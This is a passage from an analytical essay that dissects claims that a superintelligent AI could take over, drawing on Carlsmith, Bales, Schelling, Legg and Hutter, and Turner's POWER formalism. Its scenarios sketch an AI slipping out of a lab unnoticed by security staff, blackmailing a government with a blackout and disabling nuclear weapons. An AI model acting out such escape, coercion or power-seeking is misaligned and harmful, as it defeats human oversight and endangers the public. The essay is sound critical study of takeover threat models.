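Another commenter objects that the team doesn't need to outproduce everyone, because it could concentrate on a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than the world creates it. Christiano thinks AI looks better suited to productive work than to war, which also takes a lot of people and equipment. He expects governments are more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm is to rob the world without serious consequences.

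Christiano's point is persuasive for a firm whose factories the police can reach. It is weaker for a firm that supplies the police's computers, or one whose output the government can't do without. Whether a productive firm has power over the government therefore depends on what the government would lose by seizing it, and on whether anyone could run it afterwards.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a broader objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a huge increase in physical power. Davis answers that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He asks what follows if a supercomputer is to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. These examples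 don't show that a superintelligence would be weak, since humans did get power over both elephants and mice. But the argument for takeover needs a reason to expect the next increase in intelligence to resemble the one that led to humans. A defender can give one by naming something specific that chimpanzees lack, such as the ability to pass on technology, and arguing that an AI would have it.

Carlsmith's condition has the same form as the superpowers, in that it lists tasks and claims that doing them well gives a system power. He calls the standard imprecise and notes that the link between doing a task well and having power can shift dramatically as society and technology change. This matters because "today's world" means the world of 2021, while his argument is about systems that might arrive at any time up to 2070. Suppose a system can break into any bank's computers as they were in 2021.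 If banks have used AI to rewrite their software by the time the system is built, that skill might give it no power.

Carlsmith uses the condition as a filter to pick out systems whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously, and says he would rather include some that turn out not to be threatening. He has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that there is one. The filter can work without specifying a target. But a system that passes it may still be unable to disempower us. As Carlsmith warns, a system can beat the best individual workers by a wide margin without beating the best organisations of humans, equipped with the best technology and with AI systems of their own.

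His treatment of the fifth premise is among the best specified of these claims, with a target, an outcome and a deadline. He also gives the fourth premise a rough size of more than a trillion dollars of damage in 2021 money. He describes ways a system might get power and what would limit several of them. For example, hiding is harder for a system that needs factories, and training a better version of itself may take huge amounts of computing. He concludes that the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "is non-trivial". Specifying the claim seems to have made him less confident of disaster than the average book title suggests, though not confident that we are safe. His estimate for the whole argument was about 5 per cent when he published it, and over 10 per cent a year later.

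### Against whom?

Most of the definitions compare an AI with humans who are not yet trying to stop it. The exception is Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotence, which requires the change an AI causes to be unstoppable even if every human suddenly agrees to stop it. Steering the change in a different direction doesn't count as stopping it. They also don't require the AI to be generally intelligent. They compare it to a virus that kills a much more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

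This makes the claim unusually clear, but it also makes prepotence a stricter condition than a system must meet to be dangerous. People rarely agree, so a system that a united humanity could quickly switch off might still do terrible damage while governments argued about whether to do it. Critch and Krueger recognise that people might be able to prevent their own extinction at every point and still fail to do so, but such cases are not their main concern.

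The unanimity condition also causes trouble for "social acumen", the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, which is one of the paper's three examples of what might make an AI prepotent. The other two are technological autonomy, which is the ability to outdo the world's scientists and engineers, and fast replication. Suppose an AI's only source of power is that it has persuaded every government to follow its advice. If everyone agreed to stop following it, the AI would lose its power. So persuasion can only make an AI prepotent if the AI uses it to get something it would still have after people changed their minds, such as weapons or automated factories. The conversion assumption here is that people would hand over enough of these things before changing their minds.

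*Scenarios and branch points* redefines Bostrom's advantage as having effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents. This helpfully directs attention to the opponents, and one could try to list some of their moves, such as cutting the power, bombing the data centres, building a rival AI or refusing to trade. But the definition is extremely strict. A chess champion doesn't have an answer to every possible position, only to those a weaker player can bring about. Similarly, a superintelligence might win without a countermeasure to some move that no government would think of in time.

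At the other extreme, Bostrom describes a threshold that assumes no opponents. As *Superintelligence 8* explains it, a set of capabilities passes this threshold if a patient, prudent and internally coordinated agent that had them could, unopposed, take over much of the accessible universe. Human intelligence already seems to be enough. Passing the threshold is therefore not evidence that an agent could defeat opponents.

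Carlsmith comes closest to treating resistance as something that varies. He says that success depends on both the system's capability and the strength of the constraints and opposition, and he expects the future world to have better means of detecting and containing bad behaviour by AI. If a laboratory notices that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can shut the AI down, but the same AI, with the same skills, may be very difficult to get rid of if it has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

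### Who acts, and how fast

Several of these writers have in mind something other than the single system, acting alone, that "a superintelligence" suggests. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three ways AI systems might get power. The systems might be far more capable than any human, a very large number of fairly capable systems might cooperate, or people might voluntarily hand power to AI systems because they are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

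Each possibility rests on different assumptions. If millions of systems are each about as capable as a person, their power depends much more on whether they cooperate than on any superhuman ability to hack or persuade. If an army gives AI systems control of its drones, the systems don't need to be able to defeat an army. Doubting that an AI could outwit the Pentagon is therefore no reason to doubt that the Pentagon might willingly give one some control.

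An AI might also have people on its side. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, one commenter cites the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others reply that disease and large numbers of local rebels helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts about AI, answers that an AI would have help too, and that a takeover could look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. His reply shows that "everyone" can be a misleading description of the domain. If half the world helps the AI fight the other half, the AI first needs enough influence over its allies to keep them and enough force to beat its enemies, and later has to deal with the allies too.

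Some of the table's entries for speed are blank, and others are as long as several thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues choose a period of a few thousand years, although they think their arguments also apply to shorter ones. The essay on AGI ruin predicts that humanity will destroy itself within five years, and possibly within three months, of when a developer first correctly sees that it could build a human-level scientific AI within a year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves explosively.

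The plausibility of the claims depends heavily on which of these periods is meant. Over a thousand years almost any ability might have an effect, but people would also have a thousand years to notice and adapt. Over three months people would have little time to adapt, but the AI would also have little time to build anything. Christiano accepts Bostrom's view that a very fast change in capability could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without a rapid change, he sees little reason to treat AI as exceptional, so on his view the level of intelligence an AI reaches matters less than how far behind everyone else is when it gets there.

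### One claim, specified three ways

"A superintelligence would be able to take over" could mean any of the following, among many other things. The weakest version is about a laboratory:

*A superintelligence running on its developer's computers could, within a month, copy itself to machines that the developer doesn't control, while the security staff follow their usual procedures and suspect nothing.*

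The domain is a few dozen security staff, and the only issue is whether they keep the system contained. The claim still needs these conversion assumptions:

- Skill at finding flaws in software gets the system out of this particular network. That requires a flaw within its reach, or a person who will let it out.
- The system can learn how the staff monitor it without its curiosity showing up in the monitoring.
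- Machines large enough to run the system exist elsewhere, and it can rent or steal time on them without anyone asking questions.

A stronger version is about one government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, distinguishes AI-based weapons that would give a state sweeping advantages while leaving its rival's nuclear deterrent intact from a "strategic monopoly" that would upend the nuclear balance entirely. Their distinction is about states that use AI, but it works equally well for an AI acting on its own account. The following claim stays below the nuclear level:

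*After escaping, the superintelligence could within a year get the government of one nuclear-armed country to stop hunting for its copies, by threatening to cut off the country's electricity, even though ministers know what they are dealing with.*

This version assumes the following:

- Skill at hacking gives the system control of enough of the grid, for long enough, to cause serious harm.
- Ministers believe that it can carry out the threat. They also believe that it will leave the grid alone if they give in, which is a lot to believe about a system that has already deceived its developer.
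- They mind a blackout more than they mind leaving the system at large. If the threat convinces them that the system is too dangerous to live with, they will hunt harder, and Dahl's M will be negative.
- The government can't hit back effectively. Carlsmith notes that an AI may lack the "return address" that deterrence between nuclear states relies on. On the other hand, the data centres that run its copies do have addresses, if anyone can find them.

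The strongest version covers everyone and everything:

*Within ten years of escaping, the superintelligence could reach a position in which all humans acting together, with any other AI systems they have, could never again overrule it on anything.*

Its assumptions are larger:

- Scientific ability turns into working equipment within ten years, despite the need for experiments, factories and labour. Carlsmith mentions that a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars.
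- Whatever works against one nuclear-armed government works against all of them, including those that have watched it happen to somebody else.
- The defenders' AI systems don't make up the difference.
- The system's copies go on cooperating with one another, and no later invention or accident undoes its position.

Anyone who accepts the strongest version of the claim, that nobody could overrule the system on anything, must also accept that a single government's attempt to hunt it down would fail. So someone who gives the system a 0.4 chance of beating that government by any means over ten years can't consistently give it more than a 0.4 chance of beating everyone over the same period.

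This doesn't apply to the government version as it stands, because that version specifies a means. The system might gain control of the world without threatening anybody's electricity, either by earning money or because governments gave it control. A person could therefore think the strongest version more likely than the blackout, just as one can expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner without guessing the moves. Showing that the blackout wouldn't work would count against the strongest version only to the extent that other methods depended on the same assumptions. If the blackout would fail because the grid has no exploitable flaws, a different approach might still succeed. But if it would fail because ministers would never give in to a machine, every plan that relies on threatening them would face the same problem.

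## Power to act and power over people

A plan to take over the world by threatening ministers works only if the ministers give in. Other plans, such as releasing a lethal virus or covering the farmland with solar panels, don't require an AI system to get people to obey it. Baldwin's demand that claims about power specify scope and domain was about influence between states, where success means getting another government to do something. It isn't obvious that the demand applies to a system that can use the land without needing anything from the people who live on it.

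### Two meanings of "power"

Dahl was defining power-over, the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to bring things about. A carpenter who can build a staircase has power-to, even with no one else around. A foreman who can make the carpenter stay late to finish it has power-over.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* lists whether to define power as power to act or power over people among the deep and seemingly intractable disagreements about the word. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, explains that some reduce all social power to power over other people, while others treat the power to bring about outcomes as the basic notion and power over people as one form of it. A system running an automated mine with nobody nearby has no power on the first view but may have a great deal on the second.

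Writers on AI risk mostly start from the power to act. Carlsmith defines power as roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives "in a given environment". He also suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has, which can increase without anyone obeying the agent. He says "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking".

One of his examples shows why the definition should include the environment. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding them only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders. The hiders learned to shut themselves in a room with the blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to fetch the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. Controlling a ramp gives a team power in that game only because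 there are walls to get over. The hiders had no obvious use for the ramp themselves, but by taking it they left the seekers with fewer options, without persuading or threatening them.

### From AI power to human weakness

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) shows that one argument for expecting humans to lose power is invalid because it uses "power" in two senses. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, that one party's gain in power is always another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose power. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because it helps with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect them to seek power-to. But one party's gain is always another's loss only when the power is illegitimate power over someone. Power-to can increase for everyone involved. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and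 so able to do more, while her patients become healthier and can do more too.

Bales avoids the term "zero-sum", partly because using it would require measuring gains and losses on a common scale. Dahl had the same difficulty in comparing one person's power with another's.

The meaning of "power" can easily change without the writer noticing. In his abstract, Carlsmith writes of misaligned systems seeking "power over humans", while in his full statement of the same premise they seek "power". His argument doesn't depend on the difference, because he states human disempowerment as a separate premise. But a reader who assumes that disempowerment follows automatically from power-seeking is making the inference that Bales rejects.

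The conclusion could be true even though the argument is invalid, and Bales describes two better arguments for it. AI systems might acquire power over people in addition to power-to. Or they might acquire or use power-to in ways that leave people worse off. For example, a farmer who dams a river gets more water for his fields and leaves less for the village downstream, without giving the villagers any orders. Both arguments need further premises about what the systems want, what they can take, and who has those things now.

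### Three kinds of disempowerment

Bales distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. They have different causes, and an AI system could bring about one without the others.

Domination is illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach who decides how the players train, with their consent and for their benefit, has power over them without dominating them. An AI system might seek power over people to put them to work, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. To dominate them in the sense that most concerns Bales, the system must be able to control what they do and must use that ability without proper regard for their interests. (On some accounts, the ability alone is enough.) Baldwin's questions apply to domination without adjustment, because it always involves getting particular people to do something or to refrain from it.

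Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter and friends. A system could cause this without power-over, by taking the resources people live on. Bales thinks this is more likely if some systems have far-reaching goals. A system that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, always has a use for more resources, unlike one that only has to advise on a single share trade in the next minute. Many systems with modest goals might still use up what people need, as locusts can strip a field although each eats very little.

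Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The systems might leave us alone because our weapons make the Earth not worth attacking. People's daily lives could be as good as before, but nearly everything that happened would be beyond their influence.

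Bales admits that some would deny that this is disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) partly supports their side by arguing that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but lose their influence over where civilisation is going. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they have no realistic way of regaining that influence. Someone who predicts disenfranchisement therefore needs to say which decisions people would lose and for how long. For example, humanity could keep its say over the Earth but have none over the rest of the galaxy, where it has never had any.

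People could also lose influence without any system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a hypothetical state that relies on AI systems for most of its economic value and administration, and stops serving its citizens' interests. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, quotes its claim that this could happen without any coordinated power-seeking, because machines become competitive alternatives to people in almost every role. Citizens have power over governments partly because governments need their work and taxes. If governments stopped needing either, a general strike would lose its effect. Bales sets such cases aside because he is concerned with AI systems that actively take power.

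Some researchers use "disempowerment" for something much smaller. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, counts a person as disempowered if, for instance, an assistant leads her to submit a public comment that doesn't reflect her values. She hasn't lost the capacity to write one that does. Evidence that AI is already disempowering people in this sense would have almost no bearing on whether AI could take over.

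### When people are worth controlling

Bales's argument that AI systems would seek power over people works best for a middle range of capability, which he calls the "Goldilocks zone". Systems in this range are strong enough to control people and have a reason to do so, because they still benefit from people's work or need to guard against them. Weaker systems can't control people, and more capable ones have little reason to, because they can do everything better than people can and people pose no threat to them.

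If AI improves fairly continuously, it should pass through this range. But the range might not exist, because any system capable of controlling humanity might already be too capable to need to. Bales also mentions that the control might be temporary, because the system might lose interest in us as it improves.

The range would be much wider if a system's abilities were uneven. Bales notes that a system could be strong in the abilities that let it seize power and weak in others. For example, it might be able to deceive any government but still depend on people to repair power lines. It seems more natural to expect this than a system that improves at everything at the same rate, especially since, as Carlsmith points out, the world's infrastructure is designed mainly for human use.

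Even a system within the range might do better by trading with people than by forcing them. Countries often buy what other countries produce instead of trying to conquer them, because war is expensive and they might lose. A system that attacked people would risk retaliation, and people would have their own AI systems to help them, or might ally with one of its rivals. Bales adds that trade can itself give one side power over the other, as critics say of China's Belt and Road Initiative. But anyone who relies on this point has to explain how a particular economic relationship would lead to people losing control.

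People wouldn't necessarily be safer if the system were above the range. A system that gains nothing from human work has one less reason to avoid harming us. It could also still have a use for our resources, and it might take them even if it had no need to control anyone. Bales quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's extreme version of this argument, that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else.

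### Taking instead of asking

The best objection to applying Baldwin's demand to AI is that a superintelligence doesn't need influence over people. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes brute force, which is taking what you want, from coercion, which is making someone give it to you by threatening to hurt them. Coercion depends on what the victim values and fears, and it works only if he understands what the other side wants and believes he can avoid the pain by complying. Brute force only has to overcome his strength, and Schelling remarks that it works against weeds and floods as well as against armies.

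If an AI system kills people or drives them off their land, the outcome doesn't depend much on what they value or whom they believe. Baldwin's masochist can defy the threat of a beating, but a blow that knocks him out works on him as well as on anyone else. Dahl's M can still measure the result if we count "the engineers leave the system running" as a response, since killing the engineers raises the probability of that response to almost 1. But M would be just as high for brave engineers as for timid ones, so we can calculate it without knowing anything about their characters.

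This objection succeeds against part of Baldwin's case. Baldwin argued for naming the target partly because the same resource affects people with different values differently, but this reason is much weaker when the resource is a lethal virus. The objection also makes several conversion assumptions from the blackout example unnecessary, because a system that can destroy a government's ability to hunt for it doesn't need ministers to believe its threats or trust its promises.

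The objection doesn't cover every kind of takeover, though. Schelling argues that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". A policeman can knock a man unconscious, but to make the man walk to jail, he needs a hold that hurts until the man complies. Force alone is enough for extermination and expulsion, and often for taking resources. A system that wanted people to keep running its power stations would have to threaten, pay or persuade them, so their values would matter as much as Baldwin thought.

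Whether an action is force or coercion can also depend on whose point of view we take. In 1940 Churchill worried that the bombing of London might make people panic. The bombs could change Londoners' behaviour by terrifying them. A few casualties were not going to coerce his government, which saw the bombs as a cause of inefficiency because people were late for work or too frightened to do it. We therefore can't say whether the bombs were coercive without naming the people they were supposed to coerce.

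### What a capacity for force depends on

A claim about force has to specify different details from a claim about influence, but there are still many of them. Schelling says that a country with enough strength can seize, disarm or exterminate by force, and that how much is enough depends on the opponent. It also depends on the task, even when the arsenal and the opponent stay the same. Writing during the Cold War, Schelling thought it universally accepted that the United States could destroy a large part of Russia, at best arguable that it could do so without being devastated in return, and virtually out of the question that it could conquer Russia and use its economy, except by threatening disaster.

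Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and Schelling thinks the United States could probably have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, through bombing, blockade, invasion and perhaps the deliberate spread of disease. He says nuclear weapons can do little to defenceless people that an ice pick can't, but they do it faster. By this reasoning, an attacker could kill everyone without remarkable technology once nobody could resist, but would have to keep killing for a long time. Someone who claims that a superintelligence could kill everyone therefore tells readers most by explaining how people would become unable to resist, or how the system could act before they tried.

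Theories that treat power-to as the basic notion also require claims about power to include further details. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, restates Abizadeh's formula, on which an agent's social power is its capacity to bring about some type of outcome with the help of certain agents and despite others. "The system could build ten thousand armed drones" is incomplete on this formula until someone says who would help and who would try to prevent it. The materials and the deadline matter too, since a system with a drone factory and a year is far more likely to succeed than one with a rented server and a week.

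A system may need people's cooperation before it can do without them. Carlsmith notes that automated factories would be much easier for a system to control than ones that need human labour. He lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways it could get people to work for it. While it relies on these methods, its success depends partly on what the workers want, what they suspect and whom they might tell. A plan that ends in brute force may therefore depend on influence over people for its first few years.

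The defender has two good answers to this. First, the system needs its workers only to do their jobs, not to agree with the plan. A technician who thinks she is filling an order for a vaccine company may have no reason to refuse, and getting her to fill it is far easier than getting a government to surrender. Second, people may automate the factories for ordinary commercial reasons, in which case the system doesn't have to persuade them. Bales thinks the case for takeover relies partly on the claim that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems. If they do, the system will already have their cooperation when it needs it. How much influence a system needs before it can use force therefore depends on how automated the economy is, and anyone making a claim about takeover should state how much automation they assume.

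### Persuading a government to disarm, or disabling its weapons

Bostrom imagined disarming a country both by persuasion and at the press of a button. To compare the two methods, suppose a superintelligence has a year to disarm a nuclear-armed government.

If a superintelligence tries to persuade a government to give up its weapons, the domain includes the head of government, senior ministers, and the officers and technicians who would have to dismantle them. Its success depends on how much these people fear their neighbours, what they would accept in exchange, and whether they believe what it tells them. Getting them to believe it would be especially hard, because a government that gives up its weapons loses its best means of punishing anyone who breaks a promise to it. A superintelligence that understood all these people perfectly might know which minister was wavering and what would win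 him over, but it might also find that there was no offer they would accept.

If the superintelligence tries to disable the weapons, it doesn't matter whether the ministers trust it. Schelling includes disarming and disabling among the things a country can do by force. Success depends on where the weapons are, whether the superintelligence can reach their controls, and how long the crews would take to repair them. Suppose the weapons are in ten separate groups, and it has an independent 0.9 chance of disabling each. Its chance of disabling all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and even one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. If all ten groups rely on the same communications network, and a single fault in it would disable them all, the chance could be 0.9. The difference comes from how the government has arranged its weapons, so nobody could work it out from the superintelligence's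 intelligence alone.

People's beliefs matter again if the attack is slow. If it takes a week and officers notice on the second day, they might disconnect the remaining weapons, or fire them while they still can. Their choice will depend on whom they blame and how much they are willing to risk. The objection from brute force is therefore strongest when the attack is over before anyone can react. The system might also need to bribe a technician to get at the controls, and taking the government's weapons by force would then depend on the technician accepting the bribe.

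The same superintelligence could be likely to succeed by one method and unlikely to succeed by the other. Someone who thinks that politicians are gullible and submarines are well hidden will expect persuasion to work better, while someone who thinks the ministers are stubborn and their network is full of flaws will expect the opposite. The two can still agree about how intelligent the system is.

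The defender can also point out that disabling the weapons would make later influence easier. Schelling observes that France was open to threats once its army had collapsed in 1940, and that the threat of violence made Denmark submit with hardly any damage. A disarmed government might give way on many other issues, so disabling its weapons could be worth far more to the system than the weapons themselves. But military superiority doesn't always produce obedience. In Algeria the French army tried to turn the war into a contest of strength, which suited it better than a contest of terror. It couldn't keep the nationalists away from their victims, and it also failed when it resorted to inflicting pain itself. A superintelligence that had disabled a country's missiles but still had a use for its people would have to find out whether they would submit like the Danes or resist like the Algerians.

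## Definitions that make superintelligence powerful by stipulation

If "superintelligence" meant a system that achieves its goals, it would be true by definition that the people of a disarmed country would submit to one whenever that was its goal. Hardly anyone defines the word so bluntly, but one well-known definition of intelligence comes close, and it is easy to switch between that definition and the more usual one without noticing.

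### Intelligence as results

In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to machines as well as people. They compared ten definitions from psychology and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Some of the psychologists already thought of intelligence as a kind of success. Robert Sternberg, for example, defined it as people's skill in achieving whatever they want in life, within their own society and culture.

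Other experts define intelligence by listing mental abilities. Fifty-two of them signed a statement describing it as a capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter see no conflict between this description and their own definition, but they define intelligence as the effect of such capacities rather than the capacities themselves. The capacities can be measured on their own, but their effect also depends on the environment, just as a car's speed depends on the road as well as the engine's horsepower.

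On Legg and Hutter's definition, a superintelligence is a system that is far better than we are at achieving goals. The claim that a superintelligence would be powerful is then nearly true by definition and adds little information, like the claim that a champion sprinter would be fast.

Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't quite guarantee power, because a wide range of environments may not include the one that matters. In their mathematical version, each environment gives the agent observations and rewards, and the agent's score there is the total reward it can expect, which never exceeds 1. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of its scores in every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally, and those that a shorter program can describe get more weight. Suppose that hiding from one particular government is an environment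 with a weight of 0.001. A system that failed completely there would lose at most 0.001 from its overall score, so it could still be one of the most intelligent systems possible.

Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which the intelligent choice is fatal. A man puts twenty $10 notes on a table, points to one and asks, "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note if she says yes and loses it if she says no. After a few rounds, any intelligent player will say yes every time. She doesn't know that the man will shoot her if she says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed, given what the agent knows. A superintelligence confronting a government for the first time might likewise make the best choice given what it knows and still fail.

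The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the preference for simple environments. A practical test for the scores is also hard to build, because a computer can only approach the exact value, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Anyone who calls a real system superintelligent in this sense will probably rely on other evidence, such as its performance on cognitive tasks.

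### One argument, two readings

The more usual definition, which Bostrom also uses, is about cognitive tasks from the start. Someone who has both definitions in mind might accept this argument:

1. A system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks is superintelligent.
2. A superintelligent system could achieve its goals almost anywhere, even where people try to stop it.
3. So a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks could achieve its goals even where people try to stop it.

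The word "superintelligent" connects the two premises, and how much evidence each premise needs depends on what the word means.

| "Superintelligent" means | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Far better than humans at cognitive tasks | True by definition | Needs evidence |
| Far better than humans at achieving goals | Needs evidence | Nearly true by definition |

The argument is valid if "superintelligence" has the same meaning throughout, but then one of the premises needs evidence. If the meaning changes partway through, both premises can look obvious, but the conclusion no longer follows. Either way, the argument needs evidence that being very good at cognitive tasks lets a system achieve its goals against opposition. Changing the definition only moves this conversion assumption from one premise to the other.

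A hospital could make the same mistake in hiring if it reasoned that good doctors' patients recover, that Dr Lee is a good doctor because she came top in every exam, and that her patients will therefore recover. The conclusion is plausible, because the exams test what doctors need to know. But a sensible hospital would also look at what happened to her patients, because some may have been too ill to save or may have refused to take their pills.

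A careful defender of takeover claims will use "superintelligent" to describe only performance on cognitive tasks throughout, and then argue for premise 2. Legg and Hutter offer some support for that premise. They point out that an agent unable to reason, plan or learn from experience would clearly cope with fewer environments, and that people's scores on intelligence tests predict their academic performance. This makes it reasonable to expect that more cognitive ability usually helps. It doesn't show how much it helps against people who are trying to stop the agent, or whether it is enough to overcome them.

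She can also reply that some cognitive tasks already include success. Persuasion is on most lists of them, and a system can't be good at persuasion unless it persuades people. This is right, so the two definitions overlap. But then nobody can establish with written exams that a system is superhuman at "nearly all cognitive tasks".

An AI system could also win a contest with humanity without being superintelligent. In the forum discussion *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, a commenter points out that a system needs less intelligence to win if people use only a fraction of their power against it. Another complains that "super" evokes Superman, who is much stronger than the strongest human, although a system slightly better than us would technically qualify. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining "extremely powerful" by the outcome such systems could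 bring about, but their definition doesn't specify which skills would be enough to do so.

### A different shift in meaning

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also think the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, but they identify a different pair. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

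Müller and Cannon think the premise about control is true of general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater and includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. They think the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose because she can ask what the game is for, whereas a chess program only looks for the best move. Müller and Cannon imagine a future Go program clever enough to see that it could win by bribing its opponent or killing everyone, and ask why it wouldn't also see that some things matter more than winning at Go.

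This objection is about what a system would want, while the argument about cognitive tasks and goals is about what it could do. Müller and Cannon discuss the possibility of a system that understands its goal is a bad one but has no motivation to change it. Their objection wouldn't apply to that system, but we still wouldn't know whether it could achieve its goal.

Müller and Cannon accept the premise about control, provided it refers to general intelligence. The reason they report is that entities more intelligent than humans are hard to control, but this is also a conversion assumption. The premise combines a forecast about what people will build with a claim about power, and someone could accept the forecast but doubt the claim.

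Müller and Cannon ask why programs such as AlphaZero, which already play chess and Go far better than any human, aren't an existential risk. One answer is that the programs' skill doesn't extend beyond the board. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

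### Putting other agents into the definition

*Defining dangerous AI* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025) openly makes power part of the definition. It argues that the usual concept of artificial general intelligence ignores how other agents affect what a system can do. It instead proposes "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain several agents. It also examines whether the agents compete with, depend on or complement one another. It calls an AI dangerous if the AI has high power-intelligence and relations with other agents that might give it an incentive to harm them.

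This is an improvement, because anyone applying the concept has to say which class of environments they mean. An AI trader might have high power-intelligence in markets where its rivals are human and very little where they are copies of itself. Naming that class supplies a good part of what Baldwin asked for. But the concept can't show that a system that excels at cognitive tasks would have high power-intelligence. Anyone who assumes that it would is again accepting premise 1 without evidence, with a new word in place of "superintelligent".

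### POWER, and the goals it averages over

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a mathematical definition of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They model the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. They write their measure as POWER, in capitals:

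POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)], where R is drawn from D

- s is the state the agent starts in.
- R is a reward function. It gives each state a number for how good it is to be there, so it represents a goal.
- D is a probability distribution over reward functions. It specifies which goals count and how much.
- γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.
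- V*_R(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent could expect from s if it always chose the best action for R.
- R(s) is the reward for the starting state. The formula subtracts it because the agent can't change where it starts.
- E[…] is the average over reward functions drawn from D.
- (1 − γ) / γ turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards. Without it, the total could grow without limit as γ approached 1.

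For example, suppose D gives each state an independent random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down and must stay in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can move at once to either of two states, and stay there, has a POWER of 2/3, because the larger of two such rewards is 2/3 on average. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4.

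Turner and colleagues point out that these comparisons depend on D. If D gives all its weight to the goal of being shut down, the shut-down state has the highest POWER. D therefore sets the scope, because a state's POWER depends on which goals we count, just as an adviser's power over a committee depends on which bills we count. The formula has no separate term for domain. If the world contains people, their reactions are part of the rule that determines which state follows which action. So an analyst who wants to calculate a system's POWER in a dispute with ten ministers first has to work out how the ministers would respond.

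To avoid choosing a single D, Turner and colleagues consider what happens when the rewards are swapped between states. Suppose a road forks, with one town on the left and two on the right, and a traveller can't turn back after choosing. If one of the three towns contains treasure, going right is better in two of the three possible cases. More generally, they prove that if one state offers a copy of all the options that another offers, plus some more, the first state has more POWER than the second under at least as many rearrangements as it has less. This result counts every rearrangement equally, so it gives no reason to go right to a traveller who has heard that the treasure is on the left. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others.

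POWER also assumes that the agent never makes a mistake, so two agents in the same state have the same POWER even if one is much more intelligent. Turner and colleagues admit that this can give strange results. Some sequence of actions would lead any of us to buy a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that we have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version, which uses the best plan the agent knows about instead of the best possible plan.

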